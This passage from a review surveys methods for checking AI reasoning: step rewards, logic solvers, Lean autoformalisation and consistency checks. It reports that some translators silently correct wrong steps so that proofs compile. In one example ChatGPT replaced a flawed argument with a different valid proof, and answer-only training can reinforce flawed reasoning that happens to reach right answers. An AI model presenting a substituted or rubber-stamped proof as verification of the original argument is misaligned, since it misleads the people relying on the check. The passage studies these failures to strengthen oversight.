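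Ye and colleagues' alternative, PROF, uses the PRM only to decide which solutions to train on. The model writes extra solutions, and PROF keeps those with right answers and the highest step scores, along with wrong-answer solutions that either have low scores or are randomly chosen. The reward still depends only on the answer, so solutions don't get extra reward for being longer. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the better of two versions of PROF for each model.

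| Starting model | Answer reward | Blended reward | PROF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Ye and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the reasoning itself. It found flaws in the reasoning behind 8% of right answers from the model trained with the answer reward and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. The difference is small, and they acknowledge that Claude can't replace careful human checking. In a second test, they had models continue from each step, and PROF's steps led to right answers more often. This test measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, so it has the same weakness as estimated step labels.

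PROF's filter also removes only somewhat more flawed solutions than random selection would. Claude judged 26% of the untrained 7B model's solutions with right answers to be flawed. Dropping the lower-scoring half of these solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed.

### Step rewards from a logic solver

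For some problems, a program can check each step exactly. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used a logic solver, which can determine whether a set of formal statements can all be true at once. Their method, SPRING, has the model translate a puzzle's clues into formal statements and then write each step in both ordinary language and logic. SPRING uses the solver to reward steps that are *novel*, meaning that they follow from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and do not repeat a clue.

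Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cy live in houses 1, 2 and 3, with one person in each. Ann lives in house 1, and Bob does not live in house 2. A model might write these steps:

| Step | Solver's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Bob lives in house 3. | Valid and novel |
| Bob does not live in house 1. | Valid, but already follows from the first step |
| Ann lives in house 1. | Valid, but repeats a clue |
| Cy lives in house 3. | Contradictory |

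Only the first step earns the novelty reward, and the last one receives a penalty. A true but redundant step adds nothing to the score, so checking for novelty addresses the padding that spoiled the blended reward.

The solver can still approve bad reasoning if the model mistranslates a clue. SPRING reduces the reward when the translated clues have no solution or don't determine a single answer, but some mistranslations pass this check. If the model wrote that Bob does not live in house *3*, the puzzle would still have exactly one solution, with Bob in house 2, and the solver would approve steps that contradict the original clues. An answer key would catch this mistake, but not one that left the answer unchanged.

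Ali and colleagues mainly report results for final answers. SPRING beat the strongest method based on outcome rewards by up to 15.4 percentage points on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles like the one above, and by up to 11.4 points on AR-LSAT, a set of questions from a law school admission test. Ali and colleagues also found fewer contradictions in the reasoning, but the solver that identified them had also helped set the reward, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check of the original clues would be.

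### Learning to check steps from outcomes

The ORM in the 2022 experiment learned something about steps without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS, which deliberately develops this effect. A model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step and predicts whether the outcome is correct. It earns a reward only if its prediction is right. For the reasons given earlier, this should favour careful checks of the steps.

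Training on 3,200 examples raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 score on *ProcessBench* from 60.3 to 85.2. That beat GPT-5.4 (79.4) but not the older o1-mini (87.9). Two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcomes reached only 26.7 and 28.6 with the same amount of data. The gain was smaller on tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, where accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

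This is a real improvement in locating errors, but mostly in solutions that end in a wrong answer. In training, a flawed solution with a right answer has a positive outcome label, so a checker that rejects it loses the reward. *ProcessBench* can't show how much this matters. A checker could miss every flaw behind a right answer and still get an average F1 of 88.8, higher than TIPS, if it passed every sound solution and located the first error in every wrong-answer solution. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, such a checker would score 79.4. TIPS scored 80.0, so it must catch at least a few of these flaws.

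TIPS trains a model to check solutions rather than write them, so it doesn't show whether a model rewarded by such a checker would write sounder solutions.

### The case for rewarding only answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers is enough to improve reasoning. (This is a different team from the one that ran the experiment on misleading human raters.) Earlier work had found that a base model given enough attempts at each problem can match or beat the same model after reinforcement learning. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already write. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's correct answers come with bad reasoning.

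The theoretical argument concerns GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes a group of solutions to one problem. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely.

Let *p* be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does (called *g* earlier). With a large group and a standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are:

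sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −*p*(α − β) / σ

Training favours sound reasoning on average as long as sound solutions are rewarded at a higher rate (α) than flawed ones (β). If the share of sound solutions is *p* = 0.3, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.49. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of 1.00 and flawed ones −0.43.

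But these averages include flawed solutions with wrong answers. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer has an advantage of 1.20, the same as a sound solution that does. The change in the process-error rate therefore depends on β. In this example, the rate starts at 34%. If training raises *p* to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 13%. If the model also gets better at jumping to answers without a valid argument, and β rises to 0.7, the rate stays at 34%. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning that happens to produce right answers.

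One study compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An attempt counted as a success only if it had the right answer and an LLM judge approved its reasoning. By this measure, the trained model did better on AIME 2024 and 2025 for any number of attempts. The AIME 2025 result is particularly useful because those problems were published after the model's original training data was collected. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets, and the trained model did no better on a set that included many physics problems.

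The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand and ran the judge several times on each solution. The trained model kept its lead even when a solution counted as correct only if every verdict was positive. But repeated verdicts from one judge tend to share mistakes, and a measure based on 1,024 attempts is as vulnerable to a few wrong approvals here as in the miracle-step study.

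When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of right answers with approved reasoning rose steadily from the start, though they call improving it "a slow and challenging process". After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning.

This finding is compatible with the studies that favour step rewards, because they make different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared answer-based training with no reinforcement learning, while Mang and colleagues compared it with rubrics. Ye and colleagues' figures suggest that the gap between no reinforcement learning and answer-based training may be larger than the gap between answer-based training and step rewards. Claude found flaws in 26% of the untrained model's right answers, 8% after training on answers and 6% with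 PROF. However, the 26% comes from a separate analysis and may involve different problems.

The benefit of answer rewards probably also depends on how well the model reasons at the start. Uesato and colleagues took a model that had already learned to imitate human solutions and trained it further with answer rewards. Its share of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but its process-error rate did not change significantly (11.4% before, 12.1% after).

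## Proof assistants and logic solvers

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It applies fixed rules, so unlike people and LLM judges, it can't be influenced by a confident tone or a correct final answer. Ordinary reasoning must first be translated into the formal language. *Autoformalisation* does this automatically, usually with a language model. Most of the remaining risk is in the translation, because the proof assistant doesn't check whether it matches the original reasoning.

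### What Lean checks

Most of the research below uses a proof assistant called Lean. A Lean theorem starts with a formal statement, which lists some hypotheses and a conclusion. For example:

*a*, *b* and *c* are real numbers, *a* > *b*, *b* > *c* ⊢ *a* > *c*

The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion on the right follows from the hypotheses on the left. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof as a series of states, each listing the remaining goals and the facts available for reaching them. The person writing the proof moves between states with *tactics*, commands that might split a goal into cases, simplify it or prove it by citing a known result. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Many of the known results come from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain.

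Lean's tactics produce a proof object that records the inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks this object against the rules of the logic. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. Users therefore don't have to trust the tactics, or the person or AI that chose them. They do have to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Lean can report both automatically.

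Lean can also show that a statement is false, if someone proves its negation. Changing the conclusion above to *c* > *a* makes the statement false, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are a counterexample. If a search finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the statement's truth remains open, because the search may have run out of time.

A translation has to capture the reasoning in a step as well as its result. The pupil who cancelled the sixes concluded that 16/64 = 1/4, which Lean can prove by arithmetic. To test the step, someone would have to formalise the rule behind it: for any non-zero digits *a*, *b* and *c*, (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*) = *a*/*c*. Lean can refute this rule with the counterexample 12/24, which equals 1/2, while the rule gives 1/4.

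### Three versions of one theorem

Even a single sentence can be hard to translate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three formal versions of "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the real line, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. In the table, *K* is the set and *f* is the function.

| Version | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Status |
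| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | *K* is compact and not empty; *f* is continuous on *K* | There is an *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True |
| Missing hypothesis | *K* is compact; *f* is continuous on *K* | The same | False |
| Reversed quantifiers | *K* is compact and not empty; *f* is continuous on *K* | For every *y* in *K*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True but trivial |

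Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The version with the missing hypothesis is false because the empty set is compact but has no point at which *f* could reach a maximum. Mathematicians take it for granted that the set is nonempty, so the English sentence omits this condition too, and a word-for-word translation gives the false version. A prover could expose the problem by proving the negation.

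The version with reversed quantifiers is harder to catch. It lets *x* depend on *y*, so *x* = *y* always works, and the statement holds for any function on any set, even *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum. An automatic prover would quickly prove this version, and a developer who treated a successful proof as evidence of a good translation would accept it.

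In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed the meaning. They propose testing a translation with *probes*, which are statements that should or should not follow from the original theorem, or should or should not imply it. This method caught 89.6% of translations with planted changes, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At the same false-alarm rate, an LLM judge caught 63.3%, and checking whether Lean could prove the translation caught 41.2%.

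The method's definition of a faithful translation has a flaw, though. It requires only that Lean can prove that the translation and a correct version imply each other. If Lean can prove two theorems separately, it can also prove that each implies the other, because a proof can ignore the premise and establish the conclusion directly. By this definition, the version with reversed quantifiers is a faithful translation. The method can still be useful in practice because each proof search stops after 30 seconds, often too soon to prove a hard theorem from scratch. But a stronger prover could make the method less reliable.

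### Checking everyday reasoning with a solver

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply formal checking to reasoning about law and medicine as well as artificial puzzles. Their system, VeriCoT, uses a logic solver, like the one in SPRING, to test each new step against the statements already established. There are two tests:

- If the step and the established statements cannot all be true, the step contradicts them.
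- If the *negation* of the step and the established statements cannot all be true, the established statements entail the step.

A step that passes neither test is possible but unsupported, so it needs another premise.

In one example, a document contains the rule that children under 21 can get benefits if they live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A model uses four steps to answer whether he qualifies in 2023.

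| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with their parent qualifies. | The document |
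| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | |

For each step, a language model first writes a logical formula, reusing the names and relations from earlier steps where it can. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT reports the step as *untranslatable*. Otherwise, the solver looks for a *contradiction* and, if there is none, tests for entailment. The last step passes this test without added premises. For the other three, the language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what it has already established and tests again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as *ungrounded*. It then lists the premises a reader would have to accept.

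Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step claimed that Charlie is at most 15. But the premise in the table only sets an upper limit of 18, so both could be true if Charlie were 14. The solver would therefore label the claim as not following from the premise, rather than as a contradiction. To report a contradiction, VeriCoT would need another premise, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

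VeriCoT's verdict depends on a language model for both the translation and the premises. The premises matter as much as the translation, because a model could make any step pass by adding the step itself as a premise. That is harmless in the table's first row, where the question states the fact. An LLM judge can screen the premises. In the tests, it found that the source text supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to it, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable.

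The team tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column below follows from the published figures.

| Test | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter (artificial rules and facts) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

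Passing is a strong sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but hardly a sign on the biomedical questions, where solutions that failed were right almost as often. The table can't show whether the verdicts on the steps were good, because it measures only final answers, and an answer can be right even if a step lacks support.

Revising solutions in response to VeriCoT's feedback had a similar limitation. When the feedback included the LLM judge's comments, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.6%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 75.8% to 73.7%.

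### Checking each claim as the model makes it

VeriCoT checks a finished solution, whereas *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is still working on a puzzle. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat", so there is little to translate. A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts that Alice has the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's options and fills in any value that is now the only one left. If a claim would leave someone with no possible pet, the program rejects it and gives the model the reason.

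This prevents an early contradiction from spreading through the rest of the solution, but SymStep's standard is weaker than VeriCoT's. It tests only whether a claim is consistent with the claims already accepted, so it accepts a guess that fits the grid even if the guess doesn't follow from the clues.

With these checks, a small Claude model solved 12 of 14 puzzles. It solved all 14 when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next. In a separate comparison, the suggestions alone led to correct answers every time, while the checks alone did so 72% of the time. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that the model's main problem was a lack of direction rather than wrong deductions. SymStep's results are therefore better evidence that a solver can guide reasoning than that it can catch errors.

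### Translators that fix mistakes

A checker needs translations that preserve errors, but most tests of autoformalisation use only correct mathematics. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested both kinds of input. They distinguish three ways in which a formal translation can be unfaithful:

- *Error induction*: a valid step becomes a false formal statement.
- *Silent correction*: an invalid step becomes a true formal statement.
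- *Semantic drift*: the translation is true or false as it should be, but its meaning has changed.

The maximum theorem with a missing hypothesis is an example of error induction, and the version with reversed quantifiers is an example of semantic drift. (Mohammad and Sheikh use "drift" for any change in meaning.)

The team took 12,784 steps from *ProcessBench* solutions that experts had found free of errors. A language model altered each step to make it invalid, and three other models judged that 97.8% of the altered steps were invalid. Each autoformalisation system then translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. The team counted a refuted translation of an original step as error induction and a proved translation of an altered step as silent correction.

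One altered step started from the premise 3^*x* = 5 and gave 51 where the original had 45. A system called Kimina correctly treated *x* as a real number when it translated the original step, but made it a natural number when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the translated statement was true despite its false conclusion.

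Cornish and colleagues combine the errors into a lower limit on the share of unfaithful translations:

½ × error-induction rate + ½ × silent-correction rate + rate of failure to produce a usable translation.

For example, a system with rates of 2%, 30% and 8% would score 24%. The true share could be higher, because the prover sometimes reaches no verdict and the test can't detect semantic drift. A system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

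All four specialised systems often corrected errors silently. Goedel had the lowest rate of error induction and the lowest combined score of the four, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues see a conflict between reducing error induction and reducing silent correction, which probably arises because developers train these systems to write statements that Lean can prove.

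The way the rates are calculated may explain part of this pattern. The silent-correction rate is a share of all altered steps, including those for which the system produced nothing usable. Suppose two systems silently correct 20% of the steps they translate. If one fails to translate half the steps and the other a tenth, their rates will be 10% and 18%. Goedel failed less often than the other specialised systems, so it had more opportunities to correct errors.

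This can't explain the results for the four general models, which usually failed less often than the specialised systems and still corrected fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower combined scores than Goedel on every problem set. A developer who wants to check reasoning may therefore do better with a general model than with one trained for formalisation.

People's own mistakes show the same problem. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and explains the result in ordinary language. They studied 23 sessions with students from a university course in linear algebra. Experts read the students' steps and the Lean translations, and found:

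| Students' steps | Total | Translated unfaithfully | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

Only 3.5% of all steps got an unfaithful translation, but incorrect steps were about 11 times as likely to get one as correct steps. Testing only correct steps would have made the system look much safer for checking proofs than it was.

In 12 cases, the student had made a slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. A Lean statement that multiplies such matrices doesn't compile, so the translating model kept revising the statement until it did, and corrected the slip despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. In other cases, the student's wording was vague and the model turned it into a stronger claim.

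LeanSide lets students catch such changes by translating the Lean statement back into English. The model that does this isn't given the student's own text, so it can't simply repeat it. Students recognised 83% of the translations that experts had judged unfaithful. Unlike a person checking an AI system's proof, however, the students knew what the original text was meant to say.

A smaller problem was that the system marked 40 of 1,020 faithfully translated correct steps as wrong, often because its prover ran out of time. Because a proof has many steps, 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs had at least one of these false alarms.

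### A correct proof from a wrong argument

Translating a whole proof gives a model even more freedom than translating a step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a short theorem: if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, this argument for it:

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are non-negative when *x* ≥ −1.

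The factorisation is wrong. At *x* = 0, *p*(*x*) is 1 but the product is −1. The reason given for the inequality is wrong too, since *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and both factors are non-negative when *x* ≥ −1.

The user asked for a Lean version of the argument that would compile. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. A faithful translation of the original argument would have failed at the first equation, so the accepted proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument is sound.

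Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such systems work. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the proof establishes the theorem. When the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. The same kind of loop in LeanSide corrected the students' missing transposes.

Correct arguments can also change when ChatGPT writes them in Lean. In another example, the original proof diagonalizes a real symmetric matrix *A* to show that the trace of *A*² is non-negative. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips this step and writes the trace directly as a sum of squares.

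The same thing happened on a much larger scale in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper with a Lean formalisation of its results. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5. The paper and the formalisation also state different versions of a bound involving pressure and prove them by different methods.

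Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains a mistake. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem whether or not the paper's lemmas are right. But anyone who wants to use one of those lemmas elsewhere still needs to check the paper in the usual way, because a Lean proof of a weaker lemma doesn't verify the stronger one.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator, but the measured rates are a better guide to how often translators fail on ordinary proofs.

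### Making a formal proof follow the prose

Without further checks, Lean accepts a valid proof even if it doesn't follow the intended argument. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean, by design, treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called *proof irrelevance*. For example, Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by assuming that one side is longer and deriving a contradiction. Lean also accepts a proof that flips the triangle over and observes that it matches itself.

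Their system, Pistis, requires more than a proof that compiles. It splits the prose into segments and imposes five conditions:

- The segments, taken in order, make up the whole original proof.
- Each segment makes only one assertion.
- The formal versions of the assertion and its assumptions are faithful.
- The formal assertions appear in the same order as in the prose.
- Every earlier result that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion.

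Scripts can check the first, fourth and fifth conditions, but a person or a language model has to judge the other two. Pistis then fills in the detailed proof of each assertion without changing this outline, so it can't replace a wrong argument with a better one.

Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and marked 52 gaps. Thirty-three were assumptions that automated tools could not establish from what came before, and two were wrong citations in the English edition. In one of these, the text bisects a line but cites the proposition about bisecting an angle.

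Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof of another of Euclid's theorems, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof included the claim that an angle between the base and the extension of one side was a right angle. That angle is always obtuse, and Lean confirmed that the claim was false. A system that only searched for a proof of the theorem would have found one and missed the error. So far, Pistis works only in a formal system designed for Euclidean geometry.

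### The Riemann hypothesis

Many users of a proof assistant only want to know whether a theorem is true, and for them a formal proof can be enough even if nobody has read it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also checked the proof and a later 76,000-line version by computer and confirmed both (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,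 November 2026).

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but the kernel can check a proof of any length that a computer can process. People still have to confirm that the final formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis fits on a few lines: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader also has to check the definition of ζ and understand the exceptions. The definition excludes 1 because ζ has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value to ζ(1).

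A mistake in those few lines could make the whole proof irrelevant, just as reversed quantifiers ruin the maximum theorem. The risk is much smaller for a famous conjecture, whose definition many experts have examined, than for thousands of steps that a model translates by itself. Lean also checks only the formal proof, so any account of the argument in ordinary language needs a separate check.

### Reasoning that resists translation

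VeriCoT's coverage falls from 45% on artificial rules to 25% in biomedicine and 15% in tax law. The most common failure was an ungrounded step, rather than a step the model could not translate. Arguments in these fields rely on unstated background knowledge, much of which is only usually or approximately true. A doctor may reasonably conclude that a patient with certain symptoms probably has an infection, but the symptoms don't entail it. A solver can confirm that a diagnosis follows from a false rule such as "everyone with these symptoms has an infection".

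Mathematics has milder versions of the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a claim is easier to formalise if Mathlib already defines the objects it mentions. Diagrams are harder to handle, and in *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) removed problems that depend on figures before formalising solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis. They also note that arguments in analysis often leave conditions unstated, for example that a quantity isn't zero or that a series converges.

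Xie and colleagues split those solutions into 26,116 small claims, an average of 8.7 per exercise. Each claim comes with the facts available at that point in the solution, so a prover has to prove only one step at a time. An automatic solver proved only 10.9% of the claims, and an AI agent that could revise its attempts raised the total to 29.6%. The team has a Lean proof for every claim, so the remaining 70% reflect the limits of that solver and agent rather than errors in the textbook. A checker that treated every failed proof as a sign of bad reasoning would reject most of these correct claims.

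The gaps also can't measure how well a system detects errors, because they come from reference solutions and the earlier steps count as established facts.

### Formalising only part of an argument

If much of an argument resists translation, a checker can formalise the parts that don't and judge the rest in ordinary language. FaithSieve, the system that Wang and colleagues built, does this to find the first wrong step in a proof. It works as follows:

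1. A language model splits each step into smaller moves and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each move looks, then selects the earliest suspicious move and a few before it.
3. It writes down exactly what each selected move has to establish. For a proof by cases, for example, the cases must cover every possibility.
4. It translates these claims into Lean, apart from purely numerical ones, which go to an algebra program.
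5. If a translation is faithful enough, the system tries to prove or refute it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
6. A final stage combines the formal results with the model's own review.

Checking each step separately matters because a prover can skip over a local error. Suppose a proof argues from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. If the checker uses Lean to test only whether *A* implies *C*, Lean may prove it another way, and a bad inference to or from *B* will go unnoticed.

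The faithfulness score for a translation is

√(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. A translation that drops one of three premises and is otherwise perfect scores √(2/3), or about 0.82. One that loses the conclusion completely scores zero, however well it preserves the premises. A language model assigns the parts, so this check can fail too.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 Olympiad-style proofs written by GPT-4o, an older model. Experts had marked the first wrong step in each proof or judged the whole proof correct. All versions of the system below use GPT-5.4.

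| Method | Exact agreement with the experts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 judging the proof directly | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| FaithSieve with a looser faithfulness check | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without splitting the steps | 60.9% |
| Small moves reviewed in ordinary language only | 73.4% |

Formal evidence helped only when the system screened the translations strictly. With a looser check, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone, because proofs of the wrong statements caused errors in the final stage. Splitting the steps without formal evidence also gave GPT-5.4 little benefit, but it raised exact agreement for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 53.7% to 71.1%. The full system reached 74.0%.

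On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve agreed exactly with the experts on 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4 alone. It matched the experts on all 40 linear algebra proofs but on only 60% of the 30 in convex analysis, and in convex optimisation it did no better than GPT-5.4 alone.

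## Experiments that change the question or the reasoning

When an argument is hard to translate into logic and nobody knows the right answer, a reader can still catch some errors by asking a second question. The pupil who cancels digits would turn 13/34 into 1/4 but leave 21/34 alone, because it has no digit to cancel. The two fractions must add up to 1, but the pupil's answers add up to about 0.87, so at least one is wrong. Asking about 34/13 instead would not reveal the error, because the pupil would answer 4, which is the exact reciprocal of 1/4, and the two answers would agree although both are wrong.

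*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such tests for models that outperform people, because nobody can mark those models' answers. The paper describes its method as a form of metamorphic testing, in which programmers compare the results of related runs of a program. Each test uses a rule about how the true answers must be related if the questions are related in a certain way.

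### Rules for related answers

| How the claims are related | Rule for their probabilities | Answers that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One is the negation of the other | They add up to 100% | 70% and 45% |
| Each implies the next | They never fall along the chain | 50% that a team wins the World Cup, 40% that it survives the group stage |
| Exactly one must be true | They add up to 100% | 60%, 40% and 30% |
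| They say the same thing in different words | They are equal | 30% and 45% |
| One is conditional on another | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 60%, 50% and 40% |

The same rules cover plain yes-or-no answers, with 100% for yes and 0% for no.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a claim and 45% to its negation. Someone who treats these as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.15, receives $1 and always loses 15 cents. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the estimates is off by 7.5 percentage points or more.

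Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee in a market that starts at the model's probabilities. For a claim with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, it is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The example scores 0.024. A pair fails if it scores at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for probabilities of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but that pair scores 0.057.

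Even systems that play far better than people occasionally fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. In 0.09% of 200,000 positions, these changes shifted the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did.

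### Forecasts

Forecasting suits these checks because the right answer may not be known for years. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found strong violations by GPT-4 in 10.9% of negation pairs, 12.5% of rewordings and 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which links P(A if B) to P(B if A). The last figure is higher partly because, for those tests, they took the square root of the discrepancy before applying the same cutoff of 0.2, so a discrepancy of just over 0.04 was enough to count.

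Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. Across the models they tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

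Some rules are more informative than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, for example, passes seven of the study's ten checks, including negation, but breaks the conditional rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. The strong correlations come from a small set of models, and better models may simply be better at both tasks.

Making a model more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts violated those rules less but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

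Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with forecasts by GPT-5.1. One method, a language model without special training, removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The 70% and 45% example shows how accuracy on a single question can fall. Changing the estimates to 62.5% and 37.5% makes them add up to 100% and lowers the total squared error for the pair, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. But if it is true, the forecast for the claim itself is less accurate, because it dropped from 70% to 62.5%.

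Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning text, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The text therefore seems to contain useful information about which of two conflicting forecasts to trust, whether or not it fully explains either one.

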